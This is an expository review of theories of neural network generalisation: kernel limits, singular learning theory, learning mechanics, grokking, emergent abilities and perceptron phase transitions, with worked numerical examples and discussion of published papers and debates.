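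The linear model is a clear counterexample to any account of generalisation that leaves out training. In the problem with features 3 and 1 and target 10, gradient descent that starts at (−10, 30) instead of zero ends at (−7, 31), which fits the example perfectly, as (3, 1) does. But for a new input with features 1 and 0, this solution predicts −7 instead of 3. The model class, loss and data are the same, and only the starting point differs. Flatness cannot separate the two solutions either, because the loss of a linear model has the same curvature at every solution that fits perfectly, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

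Several results on networks support the same conclusion. Nakkiran and colleagues saw test error rise and fall within a single run. The architecture and training set were fixed, so only the progress of training can account for this. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) listed seven things that a good theory should do and tested their own PAC-Bayes bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. The bound tracked the effects of the data, the training set size and the architecture, and its values were reasonably close to the true errors, but it could not capture differences between optimisers. This fits Wilson's later concession that optimisers matter at the margin, though the size of their effect is still disputed.

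In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared individually trained networks with an average over many networks, sampled to approximate a Bayesian prediction. With a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, the individual networks showed the usual peak in test loss, but the average showed no pronounced peak. With all labels random, the individual networks had a loss of 8.66 at the peak, against 2.30 for the average. A loss of 2.30 (log 10) is what results from giving all ten classes equal probability, the best possible prediction for random labels, so the much higher loss of the individual networks shows that they were confidently wrong. PAC-Bayes reasoning is best suited to averages like this one, but developers usually deploy a single trained network, and the two behave very differently near the threshold. The sampling was approximate,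 and Cheng and Spiegel say that the causes of double descent are still not well understood in full generality.

Researchers agree less on what a theory of training should look at. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that gradient methods impose an implicit regularisation on deep networks, as they do on linear models. The norm of the solution cannot explain generalisation by itself, since in one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, better preprocessing of the digits halved the test error while the norm rose from 220 to 390. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* suggests that training generalises on the problems where it is fast. Zhang and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite, because their networks learned random labels easily. Others hope for a "learning mechanics", a theory of the training process modelled on physics. The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that any one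 theory will be enough. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he compares training a network to teaching a student a skill, which may be useful for tasks other than the exercises, and argues that statistics captures only part of this.

### Which tools survived

These experiments do not contradict any of the classical theorems, but for large networks the VC and Rademacher bounds are too weak to guarantee a small gap between training and test error, which is what they were designed to do. Restricting the class to the rules that training finds does not always solve this problem. The textbook warning against fitting the training data perfectly does not hold in general.

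The linear theory of benign overfitting recovers older results. When there are fewer features than examples, the shortest best-fitting solution is the ordinary least-squares solution, and its error follows the classical curve. In the formula of Bartlett, Long and colleagues, the term σ²k\*/n is the textbook error from estimating k\* coefficients from n noisy examples, and n/R_{k\*} accounts for the extra error from fitting the noise exactly. No comparable formula exists for deep networks trained in the ordinary way.

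PAC-Bayes and compression bounds survived best. Once someone has trained a network and found a short enough description of it, these bounds can certify a small gap between its error on the training data and its error on new data from the same source. A developer cannot use them to predict before training whether a given optimiser, starting point or length of training will produce such a network.

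## Whether newer theories should contain the older ones as special cases

At low speeds, Einstein's mechanics gives the same answers as Newton's. Many researchers similarly expect a theory of large AI models to give the classical result for a simple learner. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) mention the view that any complete theory must encompass the simplified settings that theorists can already solve, but they expect their own theory to break down in many small or artificial cases. Two theories that recover the classical result exactly help show how much such recovery is worth.

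### Very wide networks

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for input x with weights θ, and let θ₀ be its weights before training. If training moves the weights only slightly, a first-order approximation is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. Because the approximation is linear in the weights, it amounts to a linear regression with the gradient's entries as features. These features can depend on x in complicated ways, but training does not change them. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are by this standard:

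K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

Suppose the network's output is zero at the start, and gradient descent with small steps reduces the squared error until the network fits the training data. Its prediction for a new input is then

f(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y

where y holds the training targets, the matrix K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training examples, and k(x) holds those between the new input and each training example. This is kernel regression, an older statistical method.

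For a linear model, the gradient is x itself, and the formula gives the shortest solution that fits the data. The earlier training example has features 3 and 1 and target 10, so its kernel value with itself is 3² + 1² = 10. A new input with features 1 and 0 has a kernel value of 3 with the training example, so the prediction is 3 × 10/10 = 3, the same as the coefficients (3, 1) give.

The approximation holds for very wide networks because each weight needs to change only slightly during training. An example is a network that multiplies the outputs of m hidden units by weights of about size 1, adds up the results and divides by √m, which keeps the initial output from growing with m. Training can change the output by 1 by changing each of these weights by about 1/√m, because m such changes divided by √m add up to 1. Each weight changes by about 0.01 with 10,000 units and by about 0.001 with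 a million. As the width goes to infinity, the change in each weight shrinks towards zero, but the output can still change as much as is needed to fit the data.

In this limit, theorists can calculate quantities that classical theory only bounds. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can accurately predict the expected test error for any target function by accounting for the structure of the inputs. Theorists can also work out a network's inductive bias from its architecture, and the limit reproduces double descent.

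But in this limit, the hidden units compute the same features after training as before. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but they agree that it requires the hidden activations to change. The network compares inputs using a measure of similarity fixed at the start, as Wilson's Gaussian process does, so it uses data less efficiently. Theorists have proved that ordinary networks can learn from fewer examples than kernel methods on problems where the answer depends on only a few directions in the input.

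A different scaling brings feature learning back. If the network divides its output by m instead of √m, weight changes of 1/√m alter the output by only 1/√m, so each weight has to move by about 1, however wide the network is. Simon and colleagues show the contrast by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. Theorists call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy".

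The kernel limit therefore recovers the classical theory by removing the process that most distinguishes networks from older methods. Adding correction terms may not restore that process. According to a comment under the essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the corrected theory fixes little of the kernel's poor generalisation, whereas mean-field theory, which tracks how the whole population of hidden units changes, does better. The kernel limit may still describe part of what developers do, since recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to linear in their weights during fine-tuning, perhaps because pre-training has already supplied the features.

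### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, recovers a different classical result and does not require the features to stay fixed. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior probability distribution φ over the weights and shifts probability towards weights that predict the data well. Developers instead train networks by gradient descent. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, describes the Bayesian learner as an idealisation whose predictions researchers then test on these networks.

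For any region of weight space, let

Z = ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data. The learner's final probability for a region is proportional to Z. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

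F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient.

The second term follows from a rough argument. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to Z, because e^(−nL(w)) is far smaller for them. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (apart from logarithmic factors), which defines λ. Setting ε = 1/n gives a volume of about n^(−λ), so Z is about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and taking −log gives the formula.

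In a regular model, different weights always give different functions, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. With suitable coordinates, the excess loss over the minimum is K = w₁² + … + w_d², where d is the number of parameters. The weights with K below ε fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). So λ = d/2, and

F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

This is exactly the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since the 1970s to choose between models (they usually write it with both terms doubled).

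Neural networks are not regular. The smallest example is a network with two weights and output w₁w₂x, for data where the right answer is always zero. Its excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², so it is zero whenever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. These settings form a cross instead of a single point. The table compares this network with a regular model, with both weights ranging from −1 to 1.

| Tolerance ε | Share of settings with w₁² + w₂² below ε | Share of settings with w₁²w₂² below ε |
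|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In the regular model, making the tolerance 100 times as strict leaves a hundredth of the settings, so λ = 1, which is d/2. In the network, the first such step leaves about a sixth of the settings and the second leaves about a seventh of the remainder. With further steps, the fraction slowly approaches a tenth, the square root of a hundredth, so λ = 1/2, although both models have two weights.

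The same formula gives the error on new data. A Bayesian learner's free energy F over the whole weight space equals its total loss when it predicts each training example from the ones before. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the expected increase in F, about L + λ/n. For a regular model, λ is d/2, so the excess over L is d/2n. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, this is the textbook error of σ²d/n converted from squared error to log loss. A regular model with a million parameters and 50,000 examples would have an excess of 10, which is too large to be useful. If a network of that size had a λ of 500, its excess would be 0.01.

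### A simple solution and an accurate one

Because λ can vary from one region to another, a single network can contain competing solutions. Suppose one region holds a simple solution with L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and another holds an accurate one with L = 0.09 and λ = 50. Ignoring smaller terms, their free energies are 0.10n + 5 log n and 0.09n + 50 log n. The simple solution has the lower free energy as long as

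n / log n < (50 − 5) / (0.10 − 0.09) = 4,500

which holds until n is about 48,600. With 10,000 examples, the free energies are about 1,046 and 1,361, so the learner strongly favours the simple solution even though it fits worse. Near the crossover the preference reverses quickly. At 48,000 examples the odds are about 160 to 1 for the simple solution, and at 49,000 they are about 55 to 1 for the accurate one.

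The Bayesian information criterion cannot describe this competition because it applies the same penalty, (d/2) log n, to every solution in the same model. It would therefore favour the accurate solution at any sample size. The newer theory gives the old result for regular models and adds a prediction for networks.

*You Are What You Eat* applies the calculation to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Suppose developers write a detailed specification of good behaviour and the training data reflect it perfectly, so the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. The intended solution may need many rules and exceptions, while a shortcut that gets most cases right needs few. With the numbers above, a Bayesian learner would favour the shortcut until it had seen about 48,600 examples. Pruning and other compression methods could make the problem worse, because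 they trade accuracy for simplicity.

The paper offers one experiment as evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly. Researchers trained transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorised the training problems. This fits the theory if training steps play the role of additional data. But the simple solution was the one that generalised. The formula predicts that simple solutions come before complex ones, which is dangerous only if the simple solution is the harmful one. Nobody has measured λ for both an intended set of values and a plausible shortcut in a large model, so the argument shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

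### Does the recovery explain anything about networks?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why networks generalise. His first objection is that the theorems concern the limit of infinite data, which classical theory already covers for any class of finite VC dimension. The puzzle is why networks do well with few examples relative to their flexibility.

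Skalse also objects that the theory abstracts away from which function each setting of the weights computes. A function with low λ is easy to express in a particular model, but it need not be simple in any ordinary sense. He gives the example of a polynomial of degree four whose coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five weights, with 15 weights in all. He argues that x⁴ would have a lower λ than simpler functions.

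Commenters disputed the example, and it does not work as intended. If the inputs are well spread out, each coefficient contributes 1/2 to λ, whatever its value, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. But a model with a single weight w and output (1 − w³)x⁴ does have the property he wanted. Near w = 0, where the output is x⁴, the excess loss is proportional to w⁶, so λ = 1/6. Near w = 1, where the output is zero, the excess loss is quadratic, so λ = 1/2. By this measure, x⁴ is simpler than zero for this model, which satisfies every assumption of the theory.

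Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ does take the map into account, since it depends on the map, the prior and the true distribution together. He added that the formula λ/n for the error of a Bayesian learner is a satisfying result, comparable to what the VC dimension provides for classification, but for the average case. He is right about the definition, as the one-weight model shows, since its two values of λ come from the map. But this does not answer Skalse, who wants to know why λ should be low for neural networks trained on real data. The formula holds for every map, so it cannot explain that until someone works out λ for networks.

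Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on *You Are What You Eat*, conceded much of this in the discussion of Skalse's post. He separated the general question of how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all from the specific question of why neural networks do. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to settling the general question. He said existing results are "far from resolving" the specific one, though the theory reduces it to why networks have a low λ on natural data. He also agreed that some readers had taken expository posts to promise more than this.

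An example from Jesse Hoogland, who took part in the same discussion, hints at an answer. He described a network whose output is a chain of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them disappears, and the weights that control its position can vary without changing the output. A function with fewer bends therefore leaves more weights free, which should lower λ. Skalse agreed that low λ probably goes with simplicity in neural networks, but said that this is an additional assumption about networks and does not follow from the general theorems.

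Recovering the Bayesian information criterion did not help settle this dispute, which was about the variation in λ between solutions. In regular models, λ is the same for every solution, so the result confirmed only that the formula is right for those models, which neither side doubted.

### How far away the limit is

Murfet regards the usefulness of the infinite-data limit as an empirical question, and says the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well in small models with modest amounts of data. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, doubts that this extends to realistic networks. He compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator, the idealised spring that physicists use to approximate many systems near equilibrium. Both are exact in a limit that a real system may be far from.

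One reason is that a small imperfection can remove exact crosses and valleys in the loss. For example, if the two-weight network's excess loss becomes w₁²w₂² + 0.001(w₁² + w₂²), only one setting is perfect, the loss rises quadratically in every direction from it, and λ is 1, as in a regular model. But the imperfection is hard to detect with limited data. At the tolerance that matters for 10,000 examples, the volume of good settings still shrinks roughly as ε^0.7, and the exponent reaches only about 0.9 for a million examples, so λ = 1 is correct in the limit but too high for these amounts of data.

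Networks also have a great many weights, whereas the theorem keeps their number fixed as the data grow. Vaintrob warns that, in the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the prediction can grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. One of his examples is networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face). A mean-field calculation, confirmed by experiments, gives a free energy that depends on the distribution of weights across the whole population of neurons rather than on any single singular point. His other example is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory works there if the matrix has some components that are exactly zero and others that are clearly larger. In trained language models and similar networks, the components tend to get smaller gradually, without a gap, and the theory's prediction fails.

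Vaintrob still values much of the experimental work done under the theory's name. Researchers can estimate a quantity like λ in a trained network and find that it tracks what the network has learned, even where the limiting formula does not apply. He thinks these results support a broader analogy with thermodynamics.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues propose a programme they call learning mechanics, which studies the training process and aims to predict averages and other coarse quantities accurately. They say it should be fundamental, meaning that it starts from the equations of training, and comprehensive, meaning that it describes training, internal features and final weights in a single picture without trying to capture every detail. They also say it should be mathematical, predictive, intuitive, useful and humble. They hope it will provide, among other things, rigorous foundations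 for AI safety work.

They point to solvable cases as evidence that such a theory is possible. One is the kernel limit. Another is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in succession. It can represent only linear functions, as a single matrix can, but it learns them differently. Suppose the data contain two independent patterns, one of strength 3 and the other of strength 1. A single-layer model trained by gradient descent from zero learns half of each pattern at the same moment, after 0.69 units of time. In a two-layer network, a pattern of strength s enters as a product p of two weights. If these start out equal, p changes at the rate

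dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

Starting from p = 0.001, the network learns half of the strong pattern in 1.33 units of time and half of the weak one in 3.45. Both models end up with the same function, so a theory of final solutions would not describe how they differ during training. That difference matters when training stops early or the weak pattern is mostly noise.

Learning mechanics also includes regularities that researchers first found in experiments. One concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction. For a quadratic loss of curvature h, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more each time if h exceeds 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the threshold is 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step multiplies the distance by −1.1. Classical theory would therefore predict that training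 diverges above this threshold. In typical networks trained on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rises to about 2/η and then stays there. This happens because the loss is not exactly quadratic, and as the oscillations grow, its higher-order terms push the weights towards flatter regions.

This recovery of the classical result is more informative than the one the kernel limit provides. The calculation that gives the classical threshold for a quadratic loss also identifies the term that keeps a network stable, which a quadratic lacks.

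Of the demands Simon and colleagues make of a theory, humility bears most directly on whether it would contain the older theories as special cases. They want the theory to be explicit about where it does not apply. They anticipate that it "will break down in many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic networks. The theorems of the 1970s and 1980s cover such cases, among others, because they must hold even when an adversary chooses the problem. A theory of typical behaviour on natural data would not reproduce them, even if it were entirely correct.

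The programme has sceptics. *Quick Paper Review* welcomed the paper but doubted the stronger forms of its claim. A follow-up by the same writer a few days later, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, found parts of the work on infinite width and depth more interesting than expected. One commenter on the review argued that deep learning theory had become impressive but explained so little about the most advanced language models that theorists should turn their attention to the data. If so, the solvable cases may simplify the wrong thing, since most of them assume very simple data.

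### When to ask for recovery

The best argument for recovery is that it exposes mistakes. Linear regression is a network without hidden layers, so a formula for test error meant to hold for all networks must give σ²d/n there. Checking this takes a few lines of algebra instead of an expensive training run. Simple cases also help researchers reason, because the cross in the two-weight network is easier to picture than a valley in a billion dimensions. And a theory that reduces to an older one under stated conditions shows where the older one stops working, as the threshold for sharpness does.

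However, a simple case may lack the mechanism a newer theory explains. For example, a theory of how networks learn features does not apply to a model whose features never change. Requiring it to cover such models would favour theories like the kernel limit, which fit the older framework because they leave out feature learning.

A new theory can also recover the classical results trivially. Someone could take any speculation about large models and add that the classical bounds hold whenever test data come from the same source as the training data. The combined theory would recover all of classical theory, but the speculation would be no more credible than before. Recovering the old results supports a new theory only if the derivation uses the part that is new.

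*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) provides an example of a newer theory that contains the older one as a special case. It extends PAC-Bayes bounds to models that must work out from a prompt what the user wants. The analysis keeps the classical terms, which shrink as data accumulate, and adds error floors that do not shrink. Suppose a patient's pain has a true severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. A model cannot distinguish severities within the same tenth, so its best guess is the midpoint. If the right treatment varies around the true severity with standard deviation σ, the excess log loss is at least 1/(2400σ²), or about 0.04 for σ = 0.1, however much data the model has seen. With a hundred-point scale, the floor is a hundred times lower. It vanishes in the limit of a perfectly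 precise report, leaving only errors that more data or a better model could reduce. The floor is a property of the interface as the paper models it, and a doctor or a model could lower it by asking another question.

Other extensions also contain older results as special cases. The theorem of Aaronson and his co-authors on sparse hypotheses reduces to the 1989 result of Blumer and his colleagues when training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and Aligned-PAC, a framework for safety questions, includes ordinary PAC learning. The stated scope of both theories includes the classical setting, so it is fair to require them to recover the classical results. Learning mechanics is meant to cover only realistic deep networks, so a failure on a handcrafted example would show a limit of its scope, not refute it. A theorist could abuse this exemption by declaring any awkward result out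 of scope, so it is reasonable only if the theory's scope is specified in advance.

A newer theory must be compatible with the classical theorems, because they hold for networks of any size whenever their conditions are met. Average-case theories usually are compatible, since they tend to predict errors far below the worst-case bounds, which only limit how large the error can be. Almost any account of generalisation to inputs from a new source is compatible with the classical theorems, so compatibility is no evidence that such an account is right.

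## Sudden gains in ability and whether simple models already showed them

In the free-energy calculation, the Bayesian learner switched abruptly from the simple solution to the accurate one, even though the amount of data grew steadily. From 2022 on, researchers reported sudden gains in ability in real networks, some during training and some as models got larger. Do these gains require a new kind of theory, or had simpler learners always behaved this way?

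### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table gave x divided by y modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about the numbers only from how they combined. Training on half of the entries, the network fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps it had still learned almost nothing about the other half. Its accuracy on that half then began to climb and approached 100 per cent at around a million steps.

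The delay, called grokking, depends on the amount of training data. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose closer together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network only memorised the entries it had seen, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

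Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network computes. They trained it on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a frequency. The score is 1 for the right answer. For 50 + 80 the right answer is 17, but with k = 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, so one frequency is not enough. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores only 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others it improved slightly.

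Because they knew the mechanism, they could watch it form. The network memorised its training pairs in the first 1,400 passes over the data. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation mechanism grew steadily while the loss on both seen and unseen pairs stayed flat. The sudden drop in loss on unseen pairs came only after this gradual growth, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. The division run had no weight decay, but the noise from its small random batches may have had a similar effect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how the frequencies in two-layer networks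 arise from random starting weights and why generalisation comes late.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. They suggest that it can happen in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

Classical theory can account for both the start and the end of such a run. The unseen pairs come at random from the same table as the training pairs, and modular addition can be described in a few hundred bits. By the bound for rules that make no training errors, a 500-bit rule that fits all 3,831 training pairs is wrong on at most about 9 per cent of the table, with 95 per cent confidence. Storing the training answers individually would take about 26,000 bits, which is too many for the bound to guarantee anything. But the bound does not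 include training time, so it cannot be used to predict when a network will move from one kind of rule to the other.

### Abilities that appear with size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored at chance and large ones did much better. They called such abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from small models. In three-digit addition, for example, GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent.

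A test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences shows how hard sudden gains can be to predict. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault. Google's larger PaLM model, with a similar design and 540 billion weights, later did better than chance.

The main objection came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and that the scorer gives credit only if all L tokens are right. The success rate is then p^L. For answers of 20 tokens, a steady improvement in p looks like this:

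| Accuracy per token, p | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right, p²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

As p rises, the middle column falls evenly, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets make the jump look more sudden. A model in the first row would usually get nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

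When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The researchers also created "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. They claimed only that some reported cases were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

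The objection accounts for the shape of many curves, but it does not explain why accuracy per token improves on a given task or predict the model size at which it will reach 0.95. Wei and colleagues had already reported that the loss on several of their tasks fell smoothly while accuracy stayed at chance, but this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise. Partial credit is also not always the fairer measure. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since extended to include work from 2026, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. For someone who needs the correct sum, a model whose success rate goes from 1 to 67 per cent has gained an ability, however smoothly its accuracy per token rose.

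### Where the dispute stands

Several later experiments found sudden gains that still appear under different metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad exams during training. Performance stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. This held for accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

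Berti and colleagues describe two further cases. Gu and co-authors (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies fell below a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The threshold also appeared in the validation loss, a continuous measure. Rosie Zhao and co-authors (2026) trained between 200 and 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition, varying the random seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. A curve with only one run per size could therefore look sharp or gradual by chance. In their experiments with language models, the two groups of runs remained distinct when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

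Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models from public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This evidence against sudden gains is weaker than it looks, because a curve fitted to all the models will be smooth if each family jumps at a different size.

Some jumps in ability may happen simply because a model gains enough layers for the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that transformers cannot solve with fewer than a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong argument against the "mirage" view. The result also fits classical theory, because a transformer with too few layers has a high approximation error, and adding the missing layer removes that error at once.

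*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, states a position that was fairly settled by November 2026: the choice of metric explains some reported sudden gains but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. Researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of internal mechanism.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think that the debate over sudden jumps in performance curves misses what "emergence" means in other sciences. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes a liquid without tracking its molecules, and this kind of emergence need not be sudden. They would call an ability emergent only if the network has formed a new, coarser representation that predicts the network's behaviour without reference to individual weights. The modular-addition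 network is a good candidate, since five frequencies account for most of what it does. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and report that nobody has yet tested most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list against it.

### A jump calculated around 1990

Physicists had found a more dramatic jump in the perceptron, one of the simplest learners. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with N hidden weights labels m random inputs, and a "student" looks for weights that reproduce all the labels. The outcome depends on the number of examples per weight, α = m/N.

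One can see the jump coming by counting candidates. If a candidate differs from the teacher in a fraction f of its weights, the two disagree on a random Gaussian input with probability

ε = arccos(1 − 2f)/π

and the candidate fits all m examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The table applies this to two groups of candidates with N = 100.

| Weights that differ from the teacher's | Number of candidates | Error on new inputs | Expected to fit 100 examples | Expected to fit 150 examples |
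|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.4% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 15 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 25% | 53,000 | 0.02 |

With 100 examples, almost every student that fits the data is mediocre. Good students other than the teacher are so rare that probably none of them fit all the examples. Some mediocre students still do, only because there are so many of them, but between 100 and 150 examples they stop fitting too. Only the teacher's own weights then fit the data, so the error of a typical student falls from a substantial value to zero without passing through the small values in between.

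For large N, this count puts the jump at no more than about 1.45 examples per weight. This is an overestimate because a few unlucky samples leave a great many survivors, which inflates the average. More careful calculations correct for this. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) gives the threshold as 1.245, and *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) gives about 1.249, in agreement with the earlier prediction. No method could succeed below 1, since N unknown signs take N bits to specify and each label supplies at most one. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* derives the same kind of jump for training with heavy noise from a trade-off between a student's error and the number of students that share it, which has the same form as the free-energy trade-off in singular learning theory.

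*The Dynamics of a Genetic Algorithm for a Simple Learning Problem* observes that a search may fail to find the teacher even past the threshold, where the teacher is the only solution left. The search method can also change the transition itself. In *Statistical mechanics of continual learning*, generalisation improved continuously when training adjusted a probability distribution over the binary weights instead of the weights themselves.

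### Why the worst-case bounds are smooth

The classical bound for a finite class applies to this perceptron. There are 2^N rules, so for large N the risk of any rule that fits all the examples is at most about 0.69/α, where α is the number of examples per weight. The bound is 0.69 at α = 1, 0.55 at 1.25, 0.46 at 1.5 and 0.07 at 10. It holds at every α, but it decreases smoothly through the point where the true error drops to zero.

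The proof allows for nearly all of the 2^N rules having an error just above the tolerance. The physicists instead use the actual number of rules at each level of error. That number depends on the distribution of inputs, so a theorem that must hold for every distribution cannot use it. After the random-label experiments, Martin and Mahoney revived the physics approach in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017). They remark that a smooth upper bound does not make the bounded quantity smooth, and they regard the two theories as consistent with each other.

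They also point out that classical results usually take the limit of growing data with the class fixed, whereas the physicists let both grow in proportion, which is closer to how developers build larger networks. Learning theorists took note of these results at the time. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) cites work by David Haussler and others showing that a learning curve may contain several steep, sudden drops.

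Average-case calculations need strong assumptions to be this precise. The physicists specified the teacher, the student and the distribution of inputs. Martin and Mahoney apply the same approach to deep networks by treating noisy labels as a reduction in data per unit of capacity, and early stopping as a rise in temperature. This gives a plausible explanation of why such networks can change abruptly, but it is qualitative, and they do not calculate a threshold for any real network.

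### Switching back and forth during pre-training

In the perceptron and in grokking, the learner improves and stays improved. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that progress was less orderly in language models. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers publish the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They used six tests that take little compute and in which following a shallow pattern leads to a wrong answer. In one, the prompt shows subtraction and addition problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that follows the pattern gives the next number in the sequence.

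On this test, the OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Other tests showed similar swings. Given about 90 harmless biographical facts, the same model reliably named the historical figure they described, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming the person's doctor, ranged from 20 to 95 per cent between neighbouring checkpoints. Smaller models more often stayed with the shallow pattern throughout.

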